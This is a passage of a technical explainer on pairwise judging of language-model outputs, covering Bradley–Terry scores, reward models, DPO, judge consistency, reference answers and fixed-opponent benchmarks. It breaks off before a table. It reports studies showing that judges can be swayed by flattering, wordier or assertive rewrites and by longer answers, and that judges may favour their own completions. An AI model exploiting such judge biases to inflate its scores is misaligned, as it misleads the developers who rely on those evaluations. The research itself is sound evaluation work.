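# Pairwise comparison of language model outputs: references, ties and consistency

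## How two completions are compared and what the verdicts are for

In pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two items and picks the better one or calls a tie. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical basis in 1927, and chess ratings rest on the same kind of data. Developers of language models now use the method to compare completions, which are the answers a model produces in response to prompts. The judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads two completions of the same prompt and decides which is better or whether they tie. This decision is called a verdict. The method is most useful when there is no correct answer to check a completion against, which is the case for much of what people ask language models to do.

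### From prompt to verdict

Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences. In February 2025, Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is an earnest poem in rhymed couplets about a fish that finds new joys every day in its small bowl. Poem B rhymes more loosely and plays on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new.

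Someone choosing a poem for a small child might prefer A, and someone tired of greeting-card verse might prefer B. Lambert contrasts this choice with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer that anyone can look up. Asking a thousand readers to choose between the poems would produce a proportion, say 600 votes for B, rather than a right answer, and that number would describe the readers as much as the poems.

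To get a verdict from a person, a developer shows both poems side by side and offers a choice of buttons. The choice of buttons determines whether the person can declare a tie. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, includes a tie button. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic's researchers then reduced the eight levels to A or B before training, so faint and strong preferences for the same completion got the same label.

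To get a verdict from a language model, the developer writes a prompt for the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompt in full. It contains the original instruction, the two responses labelled A and B, the criterion (how well each response obeys a set of formatting rules), a warning to ignore length and order, and an instruction to end with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. The researchers gave each pair to the judge twice, with the responses in opposite positions, because such judges often favour one position in the prompt. A program can check formatting rules, so the researchers knew which response should win. The same prompt would work with a criterion such as "the better poem", but a program could not check the verdict.

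The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. An annotator may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Raters compare poems instead of giving each a mark out of ten because people are unsure of their marks. As another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), puts it, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Marks also mean different things to different raters, while a comparison needs no shared scale. Lambert adds that it makes sense to rely on judges in the first place because people and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a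 bad one than to write a good one.

When the judges are language models, the evidence mostly favours comparison. *MENLO* (2025), a study of native-like writing in 47 languages, found that models judged more reliably when they saw two responses side by side than when they saw one at a time, with gains of up to 18.0% in preference accuracy. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested 300 situations with six candidate replies each. Judges agreed on which of two candidates was better in 87.7% of cases when they compared each candidate with a human-written reply, and in 74.6% when they scored each candidate separately. Comparison also came closer to the majority of human rankings (.73 against .63 to .69). The exception was quality, where separate scores were already more reliable.

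Tripathi and colleagues found a serious weakness in pairwise comparison. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn prompts, and recorded which one each judge preferred. Then they rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judges evaluate the pairs again. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for verdicts derived from separate scores. They argue that putting two texts next to each other amplifies small differences in tone that a judge reading one text alone would pass over.

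A forced choice can also produce a winner when two answers hardly differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 questions with two strong answers each, and had them compare and score the answers 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge's scores significantly favoured one side overall, but both judges still picked winners. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers on purpose, so this is a stress test and probably overstates the problem for everyday pairs.

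Comparison also takes more judgments than scoring. Scoring 100 completions takes 100 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

The largest loss is information about absolute quality, which a verdict doesn't record. If both goldfish poems were bad, the judge would still pick one, and the record would look the same as if both were excellent. Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

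In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N completions and an automatic scorer trained on comparisons picks the top one. On hard prompts, the top one may only be the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of such failures in their experiments more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let annotators reject every candidate, an option most preference datasets lack. Rejection then gets a score of zero, and any completion with a positive score counts as acceptable. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a version tuned for caution made 70% fewer false acceptances.

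### Ranking and training

Verdicts are mainly used for ranking, usually of whole language models, and for training. Arena ranks models by public vote, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses it. In training, a developer collects verdicts on a model's completions and adjusts the model to produce more of what the judges preferred.

The two uses rely on the same formula but involve very different amounts of data per item. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an Arena dataset with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which gives each model over 26,000 comparisons on average. In training data, a completion is typically compared only once.

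### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. It assigns each item a score r and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose poem A has a score of 1 and poem B a score of 0. The gap is 1, so the probability that A wins a comparison is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A should win about 73 comparisons out of 100, and the model treats B's 27 wins as ordinary noise, not as mistakes that need explaining. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from the results. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The formula doesn't allow for ties, but extensions of it do.

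Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because (rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% probability that A is preferred as scores of 1 and 0. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no score on it means "good" in absolute terms. Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap from 1 to 2 and raises the probability to 88%.

A ranking can make models look further apart than their scores imply. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's rankings, lists the top two models at 1507 and 1505 points for the first week of September 2026, with the caution that the scores reflect users' preferences and not absolute ability. These are Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A two-point lead means that the top model should win 50.3% of its decided comparisons with the runner-up. The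 model in twelfth place, at 1489 points, should win about 47% of its decided comparisons with the leader.

### Training on verdicts

A developer who wants to train on verdicts cannot estimate a separate score for each completion. If each pair is compared only once, the winner has won every time, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite. Developers usually use a reward model instead, which is a language model with an extra output layer. The model reads a prompt and a completion and returns one number. Because the same network scores every text, it can learn what preferred completions have in common and use that to score completions no judge has seen.

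Training starts from the Bradley–Terry formula. For a pair in which the judge preferred A, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to that verdict:

loss = −ln P(A beats B) = ln(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

| Score gap rA − rB | P(A beats B) | Loss when the judge chose A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
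| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected completion higher, and close to zero when it scores the preferred completion higher by a wide margin. Minimizing the loss moves the two scores apart in the direction of the verdict but doesn't constrain their overall level.

The free constant can be different for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as a lemma that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. So when verdicts only compare completions of the same prompt, a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question doesn't show that the poem is better. Sun and colleagues argue that the exact probabilities are unnecessary too, because a reward model only has to put completions in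 the right order to pick the best one.

Once trained, the reward model replaces the judge. The language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and replaces each score r in the loss with β·ln(π/π₀). Here π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the completion, π₀ is the probability under a fixed starting version of the model, and β is a constant. The derivation leaves one extra term in each score, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one completion's score is subtracted from the other's, and the loss keeps its form.

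### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Verdicts based on a single score for each completion are always transitive, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the verdicts form a cycle, and no assignment of scores can reproduce all three.

A cycle can arise by chance, so it does not prove that the judge is incoherent. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and compares three poems with scores of 2, 1 and 0, one verdict on each pair will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. If the three poems are equally good, the figure is 25%.

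Calling a judge "reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again, that its verdicts on different pairs fit a single order, or that its verdicts are right. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. A judge that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is consistent on repeated pairs, but its verdicts fit no order. A judge that always picks the longer text meets the first two standards, but its verdicts on poems may still be wrong.

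Brocai and Becker (2026) show in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a model's consistency can be a poor guide to how well its ranking agrees with a human one. They had models compare 200 school texts for ease of understanding, showed each pair in both orders, and compared each model's ranking with one derived from teachers' comparisons. GPT-5.4-nano chose the same text both times in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini in 80%, but nano's ranking correlated with the teachers' at .69 and mini's at .83. The small model Gemma-3-4B chose the same text both times in only 22% of pairs, yet its ranking still correlated at .68, because it mostly reversed its choice when the texts were close in difficulty.

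Agreement between judges is not a reliable guide either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three language models scored legal reasoning and agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 for comprehensiveness, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the models' correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. This must be partly because the human average is noisy, since the three annotators barely agreed. But the models' scores clearly had something in common that the annotators' scores did not share.

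*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that a good judge needs. Its verdict should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and it should change when the quality being judged changes. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first property, the typical scores were 0.945 on the first and 0.319 on the second. These judges would do well on a test that only repeats or rephrases the question.

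For open-ended prompts, a "right" verdict has to mean one that agrees with some outside standard, usually human verdicts, and that standard is itself imperfect. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the texts could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Brocai and Becker acknowledge a similar limitation with their school texts, since what teachers think students will understand is not the same as what students understand.

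## Judging two completions with a reference answer in view

A judge that compares two completions has to work out what a good answer would look like. Developers can make this easier by adding an example answer, called a reference answer, to the prompt. The judge uses the reference as a guide, not as a third candidate, when deciding which of the two completions is better.

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The question is what her accounts for 2023 should show. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, or $7,875, to 2023. She has already paid $3,000, so she records the remaining $4,875 as owed. A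 judge given this answer only has to look for $7,875 and $4,875 in the two completions, but without it the judge must know the accounting rule and do the sums before comparing them.

A reference for the goldfish poem has no figure to look up, but a sample poem could show the judge roughly how long a "short" poem should be and what tone suits the request. The judge still has to decide how much length and tone matter.

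### RefEval and RefMatch

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much the instructions that come with the reference matter. One earlier prompt simply inserted the reference under the label "A reference output generated by a strong AI assistant". They wrote two prompts with more guidance.

In the first, RefEval, the judge decides which output follows the instruction better. The prompt presents the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge should check each output's facts against it, compare how closely each output matches its helpful and natural style, and mark down material that goes beyond it. The other instructions, to value precision and brevity and to ignore the order of the outputs, also appear in the researchers' reference-free prompt, so comparing the two prompts mostly isolates the effect of the reference.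 Neither prompt allows a tie.

In RefMatch, the judge decides which output is more similar to the reference, which this prompt calls the "ground-truth" output. The judge must first identify the features of the reference that matter for the instruction, and must ignore shared words or formatting if an output fails to do what the user asked.

The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references. The judges compared 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better output. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to offset position bias. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choice, averaged over the 11 judges.

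| Dataset (pairs) | No reference | Reference, little guidance | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural: following instructions (100) | 83.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial: the worse output looks attractive (319) | 67.8 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MT-Bench: conversations (200) | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum: summaries to order (411) | 71.0 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
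| HREF: mixed tasks such as rewriting and extraction (355) | 75.4 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| Average of the five datasets | 73.7 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 79.1 |

RefEval beat the matching reference-free prompt by 5.4 points. Supplying the reference with little guidance added 1.7 points to an older prompt that scored 72.3% without one, though the gain seems close to zero when measured against RefEval's reference-free prompt. The paper also reports a 6.8-point gain for RefEval over the older prompt without a reference, which combines the effect of the reference with the effect of better wording.

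More guidance does not always help as much. With the HREF prompt, the judge compares each response with the reference for accuracy, naturalness and how well it follows the instruction, yet the prompt averaged only 74.8%. Most of its shortfall against RefEval came from the adversarial pairs, where it scored 62.3%. The judge also has to consider which response it prefers aesthetically, which may have let attractive but worse outputs win.

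Weaker judges generally gained more from seeing a reference answer. Mistral-Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. With a reference, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 85.7%, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama without one.

The judges also agreed with each other in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%. Some of this increase would happen with any shared reference, good or bad, because all 11 judges read the same text. But accuracy also rose, so the judges were not just converging on the same mistakes.

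These pairs are easier to judge than many open-ended ones. Shi and colleagues kept only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed and left out HREF's brainstorming and open-question tasks, partly because they are more subjective. The gains might be smaller for pairs like the goldfish poems.

A judge can also improve by reasoning before it answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with giving the judge a reference answer. They tested small Qwen 3 models as judges on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better answer, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the references.

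| Qwen 3 4B as judge, accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| With a reference | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning first, no reference | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning improved accuracy more than the reference did in every category except safety. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could make little use of a reference, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, however, asking judges for an explanation before their verdict did not help (71.2% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the same style of prompt without an explanation). Those judges were older models without a built-in reasoning mode, so references may matter less for newer judges that can work out the answer themselves.

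### Who writes the reference

A person, a stronger model or the judge itself can write the reference. Human experts are the most expensive source. Krumdick and colleagues collected finance questions that each took about an hour to write, answer and check. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had three annotators mark each of 1,200 completions as right or wrong. From these they built 604 pairs, each with exactly one correct completion, and had five language models judge each pair in both orders.

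They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of pairs and chance would give 50%, then κ = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Human references improved every judge. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than the much stronger GPT-4o without one. A judge's own answer was a poor substitute on questions the judge couldn't answer. On such questions, GPT-4o's pairwise κ fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. A reference like this contains the judge's own mistake, so a completion with the same mistake looks right. Self-written references also made judges more likely to accept their own wrong completions.

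A reference mainly needs to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested GPT-4o's answers as references, using only those the experts had judged correct. Agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error on 0.61 and 0.69 overlap, so human authorship may add little beyond correctness. This makes references easier to produce, since an expert can check a model's answer instead of writing one.

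On the more open-ended pairs, self-written references made little difference. Shi and colleagues' 11 judges averaged 73.3% with their own references, 72.3% with none and 74.0% with GPT-4o's, all with the older style of prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, RefEval scored 87.6% using GPT-4o's own reference, compared with 86.8% for the reference-free prompt. We would expect this if a reference helps mainly by supplying information the judge lacks.

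The strength of the model that writes the references also matters. References from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B raised Llama-3.1-70B's judging accuracy on four datasets only from 83.2% to 83.4%, while GPT-4o's raised it to 85.6%. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B gained about two points even from Tulu's references.

Shi and colleagues tested whether human references still help a judge as strong as GPT-4o. They picked 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly and had an expert rewrite the references without seeing the completions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. The design favours improvement, because GPT-4o had misjudged every pair with a rewritten reference, so its accuracy on those pairs could not fall. The result for GPT-4.1 is somewhat stronger evidence, although the two models probably find many of the same pairs hard.

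### Good completions that differ from the reference

Every correct reference for the lease question contains the same two figures, so it makes little difference which one the judge sees. For the goldfish poems, the verdict could depend on which reference the developer happened to use. A judge following RefMatch would have good reason to choose poem A if the reference were another earnest poem in rhymed couplets, and poem B if it joked about a three-second memory. Both references could be excellent, so a reference for an open-ended task is not ground truth, even if it contains no errors.

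Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, found this problem in story writing. They had language models score single texts and compared the scores with human ratings using rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a human-written story as the reference, GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and a fine-tuned Llama judge's fell from 0.26 to 0.09. In translation, where good versions resemble each other more, a human reference raised GPT-4's correlation from 0.35 to 0.41.

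They also sorted MT-Bench pairs by how similar the completions were to an answer from GPT-4. For each pair, they chose the completion closer to that answer by BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. These choices matched human preferences more often when the completions were more like the reference. When GPT-4 judged the pairs without a reference, it was about equally accurate at every level of similarity. The experiment tests a similarity formula rather than a judge that can overlook harmless differences, so it probably overstates the problem for a language model.

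The method they proposed, RevisEval, makes a new reference for every pair:

1. A program picks one of the two completions at random.
2. A language model revises it to improve it, with the other completion as guidance that may contain mistakes.
3. The judge compares the two original completions with the revised text in view.

A reference made by revising one of the two completions stays close to what the judge has to evaluate. Choosing at random which completion to revise prevents the method from always favouring the one in a given position, but in any single pair the reference is still based on only one of them. If the revision leaves an error in place, the reference will contain it too.

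| Reference for GPT-4 as judge, accuracy (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4's own direct answer | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| A completion revised by GPT-4 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |

Average accuracy rose from 74.9% without a reference to 76.4% with GPT-4's direct answer as the reference and about 78% with RevisEval's revised completion. The difference between the two references is clearest on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the direct answer lowered accuracy and the revised completion raised it. On LLMBar, accuracy was slightly higher with the direct answer.

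Which model wrote the reference affected accuracy more than whether it revised a completion or answered directly. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as judge, replacing Llama's direct answers with GPT-4's raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.8%. Using revised completions instead of direct answers added 0.8 points when Llama wrote them and 1.6 when GPT-4 did.

RefEval gives the judge a fixed reference and some freedom in how to use it. That freedom seems to matter for strong judges. GPT-4o scored 84.6% with RefMatch, below its 86.8% without a reference, perhaps because matching leaves less room for its own judgment. But RefEval discourages content that the reference lacks, so a completion could lose because it adds a correct and useful point.

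Using several references instead of one raised accuracy only slightly in a test by Shi and colleagues. They had the judges evaluate each pair several times, each time with a reference from a different model, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The references all came from leading chat models, which may write similar answers, so the test doesn't rule out larger gains from more varied references.

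### References with errors

Some published references contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

To measure the damage, they made human-written references wrong on purpose, keeping the style but changing the final answer. They also tried correct references that belonged to other questions. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was as follows:

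| Reference | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong, in the same style | 0.21 |

The unrelated reference made no clear difference, but the wrong one cut the judges' agreement by more than half compared with judging without a reference. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct completions. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

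Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found what looks like the opposite behaviour. They tested 13 judges on factual questions, replaced the right reference with a wrong one, and asked whether an answer was correct according to the reference, so an answer that repeated the wrong reference counted as correct. The judges graded single answers rather than pairs.

GPT-4o's judging accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, when the reference was a randomly chosen wrong answer. Many judges rejected answers that plainly matched the reference because the reference contradicted their built-in knowledge. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own mistaken belief.

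Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Models trained to reason did much better. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and the reasoning version lost 13.8, while GPT-5 lost 2.3.

The two studies are consistent if a judge overrules errors it can recognise and follows those it can't. Lee and colleagues provide some support for this. GPT-4o's drop on science questions was 22.0 points when the wrong reference was a plausible answer, less than half the drop when it was a random one. An expert's mistake in a lease calculation is more like a plausible wrong answer than a random one. A judge is therefore most likely to accept a wrong reference on hard questions, where a correct one is most needed.

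Telling the judge to follow the reference more strictly would help when the reference records a fact that changed after the judge's training, but would do harm when the reference is mistaken. The first case is one reason Lee and colleagues want judges to follow references. Krumdick and colleagues recommend having people verify the references, and their results support that advice at least for questions with a right answer.

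In a pairwise comparison, an error in the reference answer does less damage if it affects both completions equally. If the reference gives a wrong date and both completions give the right one, both lose equally on that point. The error does the most damage when only one completion shares it, because a judge who trusts the reference will favor that completion on that point.

### Training on reference-guided verdicts

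Checking every reference is practical for a benchmark of 200 questions but much harder for a training set. Shi and colleagues used 60,000 instructions and had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference for each, for about $40 in total. At an hour per reference, people would have needed 60,000 hours to write them.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B were each trained in two stages. First, each model was fine-tuned to reproduce the references. Then it wrote five completions per instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with the reference in view. The judging took 600,000 comparisons per model. The best and worst of the five completions became the preferred and rejected completions for DPO. A control run used the same procedure with the reference-free prompt.

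The researchers scored the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares each completion with one by GPT-4. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
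| Then DPO, own verdicts with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, verdicts from a reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Putting the reference in the judge's prompt added 5.6 and 4.9 points for Llama and 4.9 and 2.3 for Qwen, though the 2.3-point gain is within the margin of error. The paper also reports gains of 16.5 to 21.2 points over the fine-tuned models, but most of that came from DPO on the models' own verdicts, which also worked well without references.

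The reference-guided models roughly matched those trained with ArmoRM, a reward model that required preference data. The references also helped more when given to the judge than when used in simple similarity measures. Choosing Llama's training pairs by word overlap with the reference gave an AlpacaEval score of 56.4, and choosing them by BERTScore gave 58.8.

References helped most on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. The researchers suggest that using a reference well on open-ended tasks requires more extensive training, which Llama had received.

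Weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini, improved on reference-free verdicts by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek's references, the gain was slightly smaller on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, so Arena-Hard's larger share of coding and mathematics may not explain the difference. The result supports the claim that references needn't come from the best available model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

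Only language models judged the trained models. The scores depend on these judges' preferences and on the choice of GPT-4 as the opponent.

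## Comparing every completion with one fixed opponent

A fixed opponent supplies one of the two completions in every comparison, unlike a reference answer, which helps the judge compare two other completions. To rank models A and B this way, a developer picks a third model, O, and asks the judge to compare A's completions with O's and B's completions with O's. The judge never compares A's completions directly with B's. The model with the higher win rate against O ranks higher.

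Using one fixed opponent reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairings, but comparing one of them with each of the others takes only 21. On a benchmark with 750 prompts and one verdict per prompt, that is 15,750 verdicts instead of 173,250. A 23rd model adds one pairing instead of 22. With very few models, the method may save nothing. Two models need one pairing if they are compared directly and two if each is compared with an outside opponent.

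### What two results against the same opponent imply

Suppose A beats O on 70% of prompts and B beats O on 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so each result gives a gap to O, and subtracting one from the other removes O:

rA − rO = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

rB − rO = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

rA − rB ≈ 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)) ≈ 0.61

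A should therefore beat B in about 61% of direct comparisons. *Language Model Council* (2024) recommends the Bradley–Terry model because it gives expected win rates between models that have never been compared directly.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that verdicts against one opponent carry over to direct comparison. Suppose a judge's verdicts are transitive on each of 100 prompts, B beats O on 60 of them, and A beats O on the same 60 and 10 others. A must then beat B on those 10. On the other 90, A and B both won or both lost against O, so the verdicts don't show which of them is better. A's true win rate against B could be anything from 10% to 100%. The 61% figure comes from the model's assumption that a single score describes each competitor against every opponent.

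Arena relies on a similar assumption. Its voters see many different pairings, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that transitivity lets Arena rank two models that have never played each other. Language-model judges are not always transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles in their preferences made rankings change with the opponent.

Even if the assumption holds, an indirect comparison is noisier than a direct one. With 100 prompts per pairing and independent errors, the 95% interval around the implied 61% runs from about 46% to 74%. A direct comparison on 100 prompts would need half as many verdicts and give an interval of about 51% to 71%.

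### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two benchmarks made comparison with a fixed opponent standard practice. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and revises the first, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the second.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 fairly simple instructions | 500 hard prompts from Arena users |
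| Fixed opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4 |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Order of the two completions | Random | Both orders |
| Verdict | Probability that the new model's completion is better | Five-point scale with a tie in the middle |

AlpacaEval's score is the average of the judge's probabilities, which works as a win rate. The opponent scores 50% against itself by definition.

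The original score was easy to inflate with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent itself, to answer concisely, its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. To correct for this, they use an extended Bradley–Terry formula that predicts each verdict from the gap between the two models' scores, the difference in length between the two completions, and the difficulty of the instruction. They fit the formula to the verdicts, then set the length difference to zero and compute the resulting win rate. After this correction, the same two requests produced scores of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

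The fitted formula also predicts the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, so the researchers could predict how the leaderboard would look with any other model as the opponent, without running new comparisons. For example, Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4% and Mistral Large 32.7% after the length correction. The plain Bradley–Terry calculation, which ignores differences between instructions, predicts that Opus would beat Mistral Large about 58% of the time.

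GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the fixed opponent in AlpacaEval, so it may favor its own completions. A constant preference for them would lower every other model's score by the same amount, leaving the differences between those models unchanged. A preference for long answers would change the differences, because some models write more than others. Dubois and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and five models stayed in the same order although their win rates changed.

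For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Arena and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. The researchers dropped low-scoring prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing the completions. It sees every pair in both orders, so evaluating a new model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

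Arena-Hard was designed to tell models apart, which its paper measures by the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. But the models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and many of the gaps between them were large. Developers more often want to compare models of similar quality, which is much harder.

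### Why a mid-ranked opponent works best

The choice of opponent received little attention until Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in that role in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used the second version of Arena-Hard, with 500 technical prompts and 250 creative ones, and five open models as judges. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of the 22 models on every prompt, which gave 866,250 comparisons across the five judges.

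From these data they could build two kinds of ranking for each judge. One used every pair. The other used only the comparisons with a single opponent, as a benchmark would, and they repeated it with each of the 22 models as the opponent. They then measured how closely each fixed-opponent ranking matched the all-pairs ranking, and how closely it matched Arena's ranking from human votes. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

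τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table shows some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The third column is derived from the second.

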